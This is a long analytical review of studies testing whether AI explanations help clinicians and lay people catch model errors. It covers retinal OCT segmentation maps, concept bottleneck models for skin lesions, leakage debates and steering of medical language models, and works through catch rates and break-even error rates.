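DeepMind's announcement, *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018), presented the map as an answer to the "black box" problem, since it would let eye-care professionals scrutinize a recommendation before acting on it. DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in Axios' *Google-developed AI can read eye scans as well as humans* (2018), gave another reason for the work on interpretation: "we desperately want to build trust with nurses and doctors."

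De Fauw and colleagues expected the map to help with two kinds of case. One was outright failure, where a clinician could see that the map was wrong and discard the diagnosis. In their example, a weak signal in one area of a scan led some copies of the network to mark a hole in the macula that wasn't there.

The other was the ambiguous case, where the image isn't enough to determine what the tissue is. Such cases are common. The eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of patients, even with the photographs and clinical notes. To represent this uncertainty, DeepMind trained five copies of the first network, each from a different random starting point, and each copy draws its own complete map. Five copies of the second network then process each of the five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

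The five maps differ where the image is unclear. DeepMind's viewer could play them in sequence like a video, so that the colors changed only in those regions. A clinician could use this to decide where to look, which would reduce the work of checking 128 slices. The maps differed strongly on scans from the unfamiliar scanner, and a clinician could notice this warning without knowing the correct map.

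Comparing the five maps does not help when they all contain the same mistake, or when they correctly show a finding whose importance is unclear. De Fauw and colleagues give the example of an 84-year-old man with advanced geographic atrophy, a late stage of "dry" macular degeneration in which retinal tissue wastes away. He needed a routine referral, but the system suggested an urgent one because of possible new blood vessels. The map marked bright material under the retina, which earlier vessels may have left behind. A clinician could get a good idea from the map of why the system had suggested an urgent referral, but would still have had to judge whether the material meant active disease.

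### Thirty optometrists and thirty patients

Carmichael and colleagues recruited 30 Moorfields optometrists, half of whom had more experience in its retina clinics. None had used the system before. Each assessed the same 30 patients. For each patient, they saw the age, sex, visual acuity, a photograph of the retina and the full OCT scan, and chose the most likely of ten diagnoses.

The optometrists assessed ten patients without AI, ten with a bar chart of the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and referral, and ten with both the bar chart and the map, which appeared as a colored overlay on every slice of the scan. The researchers matched the three sets of patients for diagnosis and difficulty and varied the order of the sets between groups of optometrists.

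The overlay showed the average of the five maps, so the optometrists could not see where the maps disagreed. The experiment therefore did not test the display of ambiguity that De Fauw and colleagues had proposed.

The optometrists agreed with the reference standard, an ophthalmologist's diagnosis from a face-to-face examination, in 242 of 300 readings without AI (81%), 224 with the AI's diagnosis (75%) and 204 with the diagnosis and the map (68%). The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided, so the fall from 81% to 75% doesn't mean that the AI would lower accuracy in a clinic. The difference was also barely significant, and it lost significance when they left out three patients with one particular condition. The comparison between 75% and 68% is the more useful one, because it isolates the effect of adding the map:

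| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 30 of 90 (33.3%) | +5.6 points |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 199 of 210 (94.8%) | 174 of 210 (82.9%) | −11.9 points |
| All right answers | 224 of 300 (74.7%) | 204 of 300 (68.0%) | −6.7 points |

The gain in the first row was not statistically significant, but the loss in the second row was.

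The paper gives the AI's error rate as 20% in its description of the cases but as 30% (90 of 300 readings) in its table of results. The AI's leading diagnosis may also have been wrong in one of the ambiguous cases in each set, which would explain the difference. The table is the better source because it is based on the optometrists' actual answers.

When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, optometrists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 58 of 90 readings without the map and 53 of 90 with it. In the remaining readings, they usually gave the right diagnosis (25 of 32 without the map and 30 of 37 with it).

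Even with the map, the clinicians probably caught no more of the AI's errors than they would have avoided by working without AI. They gave 242 right answers in the set without AI, and at most 210 of those could have been on scans matched to ones the AI got right. If the matching was as close as the researchers intended, at least 32 of their 90 answers on scans matched to ones the AI got wrong were therefore right. With the diagnosis and the map, they got 30 out of 90 right on the scans the AI got wrong.

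More experienced optometrists were more confident but no more accurate. The median optometrist finished all 30 cases in about 45 minutes, or 90 seconds per patient, which is a short time to review 128 slices with an overlay on each. Carmichael and colleagues ran the study online and could not observe how the optometrists used the map. Some took so long that they were probably also doing something else.

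The optometrists reported significantly more trust in the AI after the cases with the map, but they agreed with its diagnosis less often, in 227 of 300 readings with the map compared with 257 without it. Perhaps they trusted the map enough to believe it over the diagnosis. Researchers who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the map was a success.

### A break-even error rate of about 68%

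In this study, the gain in catch rate, d, was 5/90, and the correct-advice loss, c, was 25/210. The break-even error rate is therefore

e = c / (c + d) = 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.056) ≈ 0.68.

The map would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 68% of cases, and no clinic would use an AI with that error rate. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, the share of its errors that clinicians catch would have to rise by an impossible 107 percentage points to offset the correct advice they no longer follow when they see the map.

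But the 68% estimate is fragile. The 300 readings in each format came from only ten scans, three of which the AI got wrong. The gain in catch rate comes from just five extra catches. With ten, the break-even rate would have been 52%, and with none it would have been 100%.

Each format also used different scans. If one of the three scans that the AI got wrong was slightly easier in the set with the map, that alone could explain five more right answers. Adding optometrists would not fix this, because they would be reading the same few scans. The study would need to show the same scans with and without the map, either to different readers or to the same readers after a long break.

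The correct-advice loss rests on more answers than the gain does, but 16 of the 25 lost answers came from just two scans.

### A real finding and a wrong diagnosis

In one of those two scans, the retina was normal according to both the reference standard and the AI's diagnosis, but the map marked small areas of *epiretinal membrane*, a thin film of scar-like tissue on the inner surface of the retina. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed an epiretinal membrane, and the other 23 called the eye normal. On the matched scans, which had very similar bright areas, 29 called the eye normal when shown only the AI's diagnosis, and 28 did so without AI.

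In the other case, the patient had dry macular degeneration, and the AI was again right. The map marked small pockets of fluid above the wasted tissue. Fluid in the retina is a typical sign of wet macular degeneration, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form. On each of the two matched scans without a map, 29 of 30 gave the right answer. Under Moorfields' referral rules, the wet form calls for an urgent appointment, so this mistake could give a patient an urgent appointment they don't need.

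Neither map was simply wrong. The pockets were probably *pseudocysts*, small cavities that can form in degenerating tissue without any leaking vessel. De Fauw and colleagues defined the class "intraretinal fluid" as round or oval dark areas within the retina, so by their definition the color was in the right place. The class name suggested leakage, though leakage is not part of the definition.

The two networks learned different standards for what counts as disease. The first learned from examples prepared under a protocol that required people to mark every trace of a feature, even if it was harmless. The second learned from clinical diagnoses, and clinicians normally diagnose an epiretinal membrane only if it matters to the patient. De Fauw and colleagues note that small membranes may be a normal part of aging. So the system can mark a membrane on the map and classify the eye as normal,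 and both outputs can be right.

Side by side, the map and the diagnosis seem to contradict each other. A conscientious optometrist checks the marked spot, sees that the membrane really is there as a bright film, and concludes that the AI's diagnosis failed to take it into account. Checking the map more carefully would only make this mistake more likely. The optometrist needs to know whether so small a membrane matters, which the overlay doesn't show.

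Such traces may be common. Ophthalmologists marked epiretinal membrane in 326 of the 877 scans used to train the first network (37%), whereas a majority of the eight experts diagnosed it in 118 of the 997 test patients (12%). The training scans were chosen to show features of disease, so selection explains some of the gap. But the difference is threefold, so it could also reflect many membranes that a careful annotator would color in and a clinician would ignore.

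Carmichael and colleagues recommend that any visualization agree with the diagnosis it accompanies. One way to do this is to set a minimum size for a finding. *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* describes this approach for patients already being treated for wet macular degeneration. The software counted the disease as active only if fluid inside the retina had increased by more than a thousandth of a cubic millimeter since the last visit, or fluid beneath it by more than two thousandths. When it judged the disease stable, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for assessments made in ordinary care. The study tested the software alone, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better with small amounts of fluid hidden from view.

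In the Moorfields system, the second network receives the whole map, including small findings. Hiding those findings in the overlay would make it easier to reconcile with the diagnosis, but the overlay would no longer show everything the diagnosis was based on. It could also conceal early disease that a clinician ought to see. It might be better to leave the small findings visible and label them as below the size that usually matters.

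### Doubts about the reference standard

Carmichael and colleagues are cautious about calling the optometrists' answers wrong. For an eye with a trace of membrane, they consider both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" acceptable. They also think some specialists could reasonably have diagnosed wet macular degeneration in the second scan. Because the reference standard is imperfect, some of the AI's apparent errors may have been defensible too.

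The effect of these doubts on the break-even rate is easy to work out. One approach is to drop the two disputed scans and their matches. Another is to keep them but accept the 18 answers that the map seems to have prompted:

| Treatment of the two disputed scans | Correct-advice loss | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy if the AI errs in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as published | 25 of 210 (11.9%) | 68% | −10.2 points |
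| Leave them out | 9 of 150 (6.0%) | 52% | −4.8 points |
| Accept the map-prompted answers | 7 of 210 (3.3%) | 38% | −2.4 points |

Leaving out the two worst results after seeing the data favors the map, and accepting all 18 answers favors it even more. The map still lowers accuracy at any error rate a hospital would tolerate, but the remaining losses of 9 and 7 answers are small enough that they could be due to differences between the scans. With the most generous scoring, the study provides no good evidence that the map helped or harmed.

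That scoring is probably too generous for the second scan. The ophthalmologist who set the reference standard had examined the patient in person, and an unnecessary urgent referral uses up an appointment even if the diagnosis was defensible. The doubt is more persuasive for the trace of membrane, because the disagreement is about whether to name the finding, not whether it is there.

The mix of cases matters more than the scoring. A specialist judged the scan ambiguous in half of the 30 cases. Optometrists are less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the scan is clear, so the 11.9-point loss when the AI's advice was correct would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

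### Marked fluid in patients already receiving treatment

*Does real-time artificial intelligence-based visual pathology enhancement of three-dimensional optical coherence tomography* (Holz, Abreu-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of RAZORBILL, a study in five countries. It was designed to avoid the problem of comparing different scans by having ophthalmologists review the same OCT scans twice, eight weeks apart, once with the software's markings and once without. Half would start with the marked version. The plan was to collect scans from 720 patients and have six ophthalmologists review each scan.

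All the patients had wet macular degeneration, and the reviewers had to judge whether it was still active. Active disease usually means the patient needs another injection. The software colored the fluid in and around the retina on the scans and measured its volume. It did not diagnose or recommend treatment.

Holz and colleagues, who included staff from the drug company Novartis, had good reason to expect that marking the fluid would help doctors notice it. In an earlier study, doctors had seen no sign of disease activity in 380 of 2,286 scan readings (16.6%) in which a specialist reading center had found some.

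Showing the AI's markings made no detectable difference to whether reviewers judged the disease active. Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment*, report an odds ratio of 1.078 between scans with and without the markings (p = 0.229). They give "odds" of 0.759 with the markings and 0.772 without, but these figures fit the ratio only if they are probabilities. If so, reviewers judged the disease active in about 76% of the marked scans and 77% of the plain ones.

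The markings also made little difference to how much the reviewers agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.416 with the markings and 0.402 without. Since they saw the same colored fluid and still disagreed this much, they were probably disagreeing about how much fluid counts as active disease, which a more accurate outline would not resolve.

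RAZORBILL did not measure whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes, because the reviewers had no AI diagnosis to reject. Its main comparison was how often reviewers judged the disease active, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. If the markings had led reviewers to notice fluid they would have overlooked in 30 scans and to judge the fluid trivial in another 30, the total would have stayed the same.

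The result suggests that coloring fluid on a scan doesn't always lead people to diagnose more disease, although it seems to have done so with the 11 optometrists. The ophthalmologists already knew that every patient had wet macular degeneration, so a pocket of fluid could not suggest a new diagnosis. They also had volume measurements and could compare scans from up to two earlier visits. The optometrists had scans from only one visit and no measurements to help them decide whether the fluid mattered.

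### The Moorfields system outside the hospital

The HERMES trial, run in opticians' practices around Britain, mainly tested whether hospital specialists could reduce unnecessary referrals by reviewing patients' scans remotely. It also separately evaluated the Moorfields AI system, by then named Octane. *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports both sets of results.

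HERMES did not test clinicians' use of the map. The trial's protocol, published in advance as *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022), specified that the researchers would record the AI's decisions but not act on them. The researchers interviewed patients and professionals about their views of the technology, and Sharma and colleagues list human–AI interaction as future work. The trial therefore provides no catch rate or correct-advice loss, but it does show how often the system works and how often it errs outside the hospital that helped build it.

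Octane could not process images from 192 of the 396 participants (48.5%), so it produced nothing to check for them. It supported scanners from two manufacturers, and 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format. De Fauw and colleagues had shown that retraining the first network could adapt the system to a new device, but someone has to do that work for each device and file format in use.

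When Octane did produce a result, it was less accurate than the hospital experts. Among patients who needed a referral, it chose the wrong urgency for 14.8%, compared with 2.8% for the human assessors, who also had the patient's history and preferences. It did about as well as the community optometrists on urgent referrals, although the numbers were very small. It identified 68.1% of the retinal diagnoses in the reference standard.

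That last figure suggests that the diagnostic error rate in these practices may be closer to the 30% in Carmichael and colleagues' test than to the 5.5% referral error rate from 2018. Even so, an error rate of around 32% would be below the break-even rate in all three versions of the calculation.

Octane's most frequent referral error was sending people to the hospital unnecessarily. It detected 96.4% of the patients who needed a referral but correctly cleared only 20.0% of those who did not. The published percentages imply that it referred 191 of the 204 patients and that clinicians considered 28 of those referrals unnecessary.

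Sharma and colleagues then compared the same decisions with a second standard, Octane's own preset referral rules, and found that all 191 referrals were correct by that standard. The 28 patients had conditions that require a hospital referral under those rules, but clinicians who knew more about the patients decided that they didn't need to go. An optometrist checking the map for mistakes might have found none in these 28 cases, because the disagreement was over which findings need a hospital appointment.

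## Skin lesions: dermatologists correcting the features an AI detected

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) gave dermatologists a concept bottleneck model, which let them edit the features it detected. The optometrists in the Moorfields experiment could only look at the AI's map. The researchers recorded which features the dermatologists edited and what they diagnosed.

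### How an edit changes the diagnosis

To train a concept bottleneck model, developers need images that experts have labeled with both the diagnosis and the features. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 examples from a collection of knee X-rays.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model's two parts: g, which scores the features, and f, which turns the scores into a diagnosis. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' feature scores. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores, so it can adjust to g's usual mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together, and g can shift its feature scores in whatever way improves f's diagnoses.

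Using the features as an intermediate step didn't make the model worse at grading knees. Its typical error was 0.418 of a grade with joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The jointly trained model did slightly worse at naming bird species, getting 19.9% of photographs wrong compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

If a model's final stage is linear, anyone can calculate by hand how editing a feature will change the output. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built a model of this kind that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign from 22 features. Positive weights push the result toward "malignant." The weight is +1.190 for an ulcer, +0.746 for black color and −0.711 for a scar.

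For a simplified example, take those three weights, ignore the other 19 features, score each feature from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and invent a starting value of −0.5. The model calls a lesion malignant if the total is above zero. Suppose it scores a lesion 0.1 for ulcer, 0.8 for black and 0.6 for scar:

−0.5 + (1.190 × 0.1) + (0.746 × 0.8) − (0.711 × 0.6) = −0.21.

The diagnosis is benign. A dermatologist who sees that the lesion is ulcerated raises the ulcer score from 0.1 to 1. That adds 1.190 × 0.9 = 1.07 to the total, bringing it to 0.86, and the diagnosis changes to malignant.

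The effect of an edit is the size of the change multiplied by the feature's weight, so correcting a feature with a small weight makes little difference, even if the original score was very wrong.

### Corrections made by a program

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by having a program replace some of the model's feature scores with the true values from the dataset. Accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network, so the part of the model that makes predictions from the features worked well when given correct ones.

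Unlike a clinician, though, the program never overlooked a wrong score or changed a correct one, and it didn't have to decide whether to believe the recomputed diagnosis. The simulation therefore guaranteed two of the four steps in catching an error: looking at it and recognizing it. People find errors less reliably, although lay participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) edited far more often when the AI had a feature wrong.

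The true values were also unusually helpful. Radiologists use the same features directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so replacing the model's scores with theirs almost automatically brings its grade close to theirs. For the birds, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same feature values, so the true features nearly identify the species. A clinician's edits, by contrast, are one person's opinion of one image and may not match the labels the model learned from.

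### Twelve dermatologists and ten photographs

Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors (consultants and trainees) with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed the same ten photographs, which showed either melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The doctors saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 features, and could move a slider for each feature to update the diagnosis. Half the doctors also saw heat maps.

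The model was trained on SkinCon's photographs and feature labels. It was right on 88.5% of a larger test set but on only seven of the ten study images. Its accuracy on features was 91.2%, which is high partly because most features are absent from most images. In one check of SkinCon's labels, 323 images had 1,082 marked features, or just over three each. At that rate, a model that called all 22 features absent every time would be right about 85% of the time.

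Seven of the 12 participants made a total of 93 edits, and two people made nearly 60 of them. In 48 edits, a participant moved a slider once, to one end or close to it, which Furby and colleagues count as correcting an error. In the other 45, participants chose an intermediate value or moved the same slider repeatedly, often to see how the model would respond.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

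| | With edits | Without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's initial diagnosis, by case | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 72 of 88 (81.8%) |
| Right diagnoses, by participant | 55 of 70 (78.6%) | 39 of 50 (78.0%) |

The second row compares all the answers of the seven people who edited at least once with all the answers of the five who never did. There is no real difference, since one more right answer from the five would have put them ahead.

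After the edits, the feature scores usually matched SkinCon's labels at least as well as before. But the model's diagnoses were about as accurate as the originals with one to three edits, and became less accurate with more edits.

Furby and colleagues do not report a catch rate, but their totals allow an estimate. The AI was wrong on three images, which account for 36 of the 120 readings. Let a be the number of correct diagnoses the participants accepted and b the number of wrong ones they rejected. If every answer was one of the two diseases, the participants were right in a + b = 94 readings and agreed with the AI in a + (36 − b) = 93. This gives a = 75.5 and b = 18.5, which are not whole numbers, so at least one published total must be off by a reading. The participants therefore caught about half of the AI's errors and rejected about one in ten of its correct diagnoses.

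The experiment can't show how much the features contributed to either figure, because every participant saw them and nobody diagnosed the photographs without AI. Furby and colleagues also chose the two diseases because they look quite different, so dermatologists may have caught most of the errors just by looking at the photograph.

### Did editing make trust more accurate?

Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped dermatologists calibrate their trust. The dermatologists agreed with the initial diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases they edited, close to the AI's 70% accuracy, and in 81.8% of the cases they left alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The higher agreement on unedited cases suggests overtrust.

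It is at least as likely that dermatologists edited cases because they already disagreed with the AI. Someone who sees a melanoma and reads "benign" has a good reason to look for a faulty feature. Both explanations predict less agreement on edited cases. Furby and colleagues could have distinguished between them by asking for a diagnosis before the editing began, but they didn't.

The evidence is also thin. The dermatologists agreed with the AI 21 times on edited cases. If they had agreed as often as they did on the other cases, the count would have been about 26. Two people made most of the edits, so their habits alone could explain the difference of five readings.

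Agreeing with an AI about as often as it is right doesn't show good judgment. Someone who accepted 70% of this model's diagnoses at random would accept them as often as they are right, but would correctly accept or reject a diagnosis only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The 70% is also the AI's accuracy on all ten images, not just the edited cases. If people mostly edited when the AI was wrong, then agreeing with it 65.6% of the time would be far too often.

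On edited cases, dermatologists agreed with the model's last diagnosis 65.6% of the time, the same rate as with its first. Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose to 78.1% when they accounted for the edits, which they interpret as greater trust. But the higher figure counts a dermatologist as agreeing if the answer matched any diagnosis the model displayed, before or after an edit. There were only two possible diagnoses, so if the model switched even once, any answer would count as agreement.

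The participants with heat maps made 11 of the 93 edits. They were right in 49 of 60 readings, slightly more often than the others, who were right in 45 of 60. With six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

A better experiment would first collect each dermatologist's diagnosis, then let the dermatologist edit the AI's detected features on a random half of the cases. A separate group would see only the AI's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues did include groups that saw no features in a companion study of lay people playing blackjack.

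### Correct features, wrong diagnosis

Of the 93 edits, 44 switched a feature from present to absent or the reverse, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weights features differently than dermatologists do.

In the numerical example, suppose the dermatologist leaves the ulcer score alone but raises the scar score from 0.6 to 1, because the scar is plain to see. The total falls from −0.21 to −0.50, which moves the model's prediction further toward "benign." But as Daneshjou and colleagues point out, skin cancer can come back near the scar from an earlier removal. A dermatologist who knows this patient's history might mark the scar as a warning sign, and the model would count it as evidence that the lesion is benign.

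Dermatologists can also disagree about whether a feature is present. A single dermatologist labeled each SkinCon image, and colleagues who independently relabeled 956 images agreed with the labels 94% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of agreement if it counts features that both sides left unmarked. Images had only about three marks each out of 48 possible features, so someone who marked nothing would then have agreed about 93% of the time.

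Even with sensible weights and undisputed features, the list may not contain enough information to tell two diseases apart. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for such cases in Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 magnified skin images labeled with the seven features of a standard melanoma checklist. The images have 305 combinations of features, 50 of which occur in both melanomas and other lesions.

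Four images, for instance, share irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a bluish-white veil, but only two are melanomas. A model that uses only the seven features has to give all four the same diagnosis, so it gets two wrong.

The same reasoning gives the maximum accuracy for the whole dataset. A perfect model could correctly classify all 705 images whose combination of features always goes with one diagnosis. For the other 306, its best option would be to choose the more common diagnosis for each combination, which would be right 226 times. The maximum is therefore 931 of 1,011, or 92.1%.

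More than half of the melanomas (136 of 252) have the same combination of the seven features as at least one lesion that is not melanoma. In these cases, a dermatologist could confirm that the AI detected all seven features correctly, and its diagnosis could still be wrong. To catch the error, she would have to rely on something other than those features.

The real limit for a model that uses only these features is probably lower than 92.1%. Each combination has only about three images on average, and a combination that occurs once can't conflict with anything. A larger collection would probably contain more conflicts.

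Nápoles and colleagues also produced a version of the dataset without the 306 conflicting images. The best model they trained on it reached 90% accuracy, but patients with ambiguous combinations would still need a diagnosis in a clinic.

### The argument over leakage

A model can exceed that limit through leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines the amount of leakage as the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible model that uses the true features. A model that scored 95% on Derm7pt from its seven feature scores would have 2.9 percentage points of leakage.

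The exact value of a score can carry the extra information. For example, a jointly trained model might give the bluish-white veil a score of 0.9 in melanomas and 0.7 in harmless moles, although the veil is present in both. The diagnosis stage can use this difference, while a dermatologist sees "veil present" and agrees. If she confirms the veil in a harmless mole by moving the slider to 1, she removes the information that distinguished it from a melanoma, and the model may call it a melanoma even though her edit was correct.

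Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final stage prevents this, but brings back the limit of 92.1%. Researchers have mostly treated leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, because lists of features are nearly always incomplete and nobody will use an inaccurate model just because it is easy to interpret.

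Espinosa Zarlenga's main evidence comes from the bird photographs, with the feature list cut to 22. A model designed to avoid leakage identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unlabeled values alongside the 22 features reached 73.3% and detected the features about equally well. The two models also relied on nearly the same features, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five most important for a species.

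Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the model keeps the information about the diagnosis that the feature list leaves out and stores its information about each feature in the part that an edit changes. Developers can encourage this by penalizing the model during training for errors it makes when all its features have their true values. With that penalty, several leaky models that had stopped benefiting from edits became more accurate as a program corrected more features.

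This is a good argument for accuracy, but it doesn't help a clinician find an error. If 500 unlabeled values contribute to a diagnosis, a clinician can't detect a mistake in one of them by checking the 22 named features. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of features is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. The listed features can't fully explain the disease, but if a leak-free model is linear, a clinician can use its features and weights to reproduce its diagnosis exactly.

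Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues dispute the claim that the two conditions make edits safe in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). They prove that correcting a feature can make predictions arbitrarily worse even when one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly. They also note that the training penalty applies only when all the features are correct, but users usually correct only a few. The dermatologists in Furby and colleagues' study, for example, changed an average of 2.5 of the 22 features in each case they edited.

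Correcting only some features can do harm even without leakage, if two errors had been canceling each other out. Suppose an ulcerated cancer is not black and has no scar, but the model in the earlier example scores it 0.1 for ulcer and 1 for black:

| Edit | Total | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | Malignant (right) |
| Black corrected to 0 | −0.38 | Benign (wrong) |
| Black corrected to 0 and ulcer to 1 | 0.69 | Malignant (right) |

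A dermatologist who noticed and corrected only the AI's false report of black color would change its diagnosis from correct to incorrect, and would miss the cancer if she believed the new result.

Verghese and colleagues found that edits did more harm when the feature list left out more of the relevant information. They propose a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more feature increases the model's error. Using both penalties made harmful partial edits much rarer and less severe without reducing accuracy. The tests used true feature values, so they don't cover mistaken edits.

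### Finding an error and fixing it

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, separated detecting a problem inside a model from correcting its answer. They gave two language models 400 written patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or a cardiac emergency. A program then altered the models' internal values to try to make them identify the hazards they had missed.

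One of the models, Steerling-8B, has a layer of 33,732 medical concepts that users can adjust. The other, Qwen 2.5 7B, is a general-purpose model and has no such layer, so Basu and colleagues used other methods. One method adjusted features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many components. The others shifted the model's activity in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones.

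| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strongest setting | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: "truthfulness" direction, strongest setting | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

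Adjusting the relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than adjusting random ones, and both lost more hazards than they recovered. Nearly all the concept values were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concept layer contributes almost nothing to the model's answers. A clinician could therefore correct these concepts without improving the model's advice.

Detection seemed to go much better. A simple classifier that read Qwen's internal activity distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. In its written answers, Qwen identified only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

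That gap is probably too large. An AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, so subtracting one from the other means little. The 45% also came from a program that searched the answers for keywords, and a more careful version raised it to 73%.

The cases may have made detection easier. One physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for research, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

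A tool that detects likely errors could still be useful even if it can't fix them. Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier to flag cases for a person to review. A dermatologist can likewise treat a wrong feature as a reason to distrust the model's diagnosis and make her own, without having the model recompute anything.

### What newer medical models have tested

Developers of newer medical concept models have more often asked clinicians to evaluate the concepts than tested whether the concepts help clinicians catch errors. CLEAR (2026), by Tianyu Han's team, interprets chest X-rays by comparing them with 368,294 short observations taken from radiologists' reports, such as "mild cardiomegaly." Its training data included 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports, according to its Hugging Face page.

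In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, a referee called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable." Han's team responded with an example in which CLEAR, trained to recognize an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest), had come to depend on signs of collapsed lung tissue. They removed the irrelevant observations and refitted the final stage, and the AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784. An older model, CheXzero, had scored 0.896 without training on labeled examples of the condition, so the repair recovered only part of the lost performance.

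Here a developer fixed a systematic fault, rather than a clinician correcting one patient's diagnosis. Han's team also asked three radiologists to rate the ten most important observations for each of 13 diagnoses, and on average they judged 89.8% relevant. For an enlarged mediastinum, they judged 80% of the observations to be real findings that were not specific to the condition, so they could see the same fault. But they rated lists for whole diagnoses and did not decide whether to accept or reject the AI's answer for individual patients, so their ratings don't measure how often clinicians catch its errors.

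*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reports gastroenterologists' views on three kinds of explanation they were shown. It concludes that the explanations were more useful to developers than to doctors and were not ready for the clinic.

*An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026), SmartX Lab's paper on ConceptCLIP, came closer to testing error detection. Eight clinicians made 252 assessments of 92 cases. They first saw the image and the AI's prediction, then a heat map showing where the model had located a medical concept. Their accuracy in identifying clinical findings rose from 68.1% to 76.2%. The radiologists' average trust in the AI rose by 1.25 points when it was right and fell by 1.08 points when it was wrong.

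Trust changed in the right direction, unlike in some earlier experiments. But the accuracy figures combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong, and they measure findings rather than final diagnoses, so they don't give a catch rate or a correct-advice loss. Some of the accuracy gain may also come from looking at the image twice, since every clinician judged the case before seeing the heat map and again afterward.

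## Tests with lay people: seeing an AI's detected features versus editing them

Experiments with lay people can separate the effect of seeing an AI's detected features from the effect of editing them, because there are enough volunteers for a group with each kind of help. Furby and colleagues' dermatology experiment could not separate these effects.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), by Alessandro Bogani, Nicola Debole and colleagues, reports two experiments with lay people. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two species each sparrow in a set of photographs belonged to. Some participants worked without AI, and some saw only the label that a concept bottleneck model had predicted. Others also saw which of six features the model had detected, such as time pressure in an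 email or a striped chest on a bird. The rest could also switch those features on or off and see whether the label changed.

Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model had mislabeled. Participants never learned whether their answers were right. All groups judged items from the same pool, which avoids a weakness of the Moorfields experiment, where each display came with different scans.

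### Fraudulent emails

On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the features were right 68% of the time (p = 0.047). With 20% of the labels wrong, that gain is worth

0.20 × 13 = 2.6 points

of overall accuracy, or 26 more right answers in 1,000 emails. Overall accuracy actually rose from 81% to 83%. Those averages imply that both groups did about equally well on the correctly labeled emails, at roughly 88% with the label only and 87% with the features. The break-even error rate would then be about 5%, compared with 68% for the Moorfields map.

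That 5% is rough. The margin of error is wide enough to include a 3-point loss on correct advice, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. The model was also wrong on only 7.7% of a larger set of test emails, and at that rate a 13-point gain would add only 1 point of accuracy before subtracting any loss. All the wrong labels came from six emails, so the features may have helped with two or three of them rather than with misclassified emails in general.

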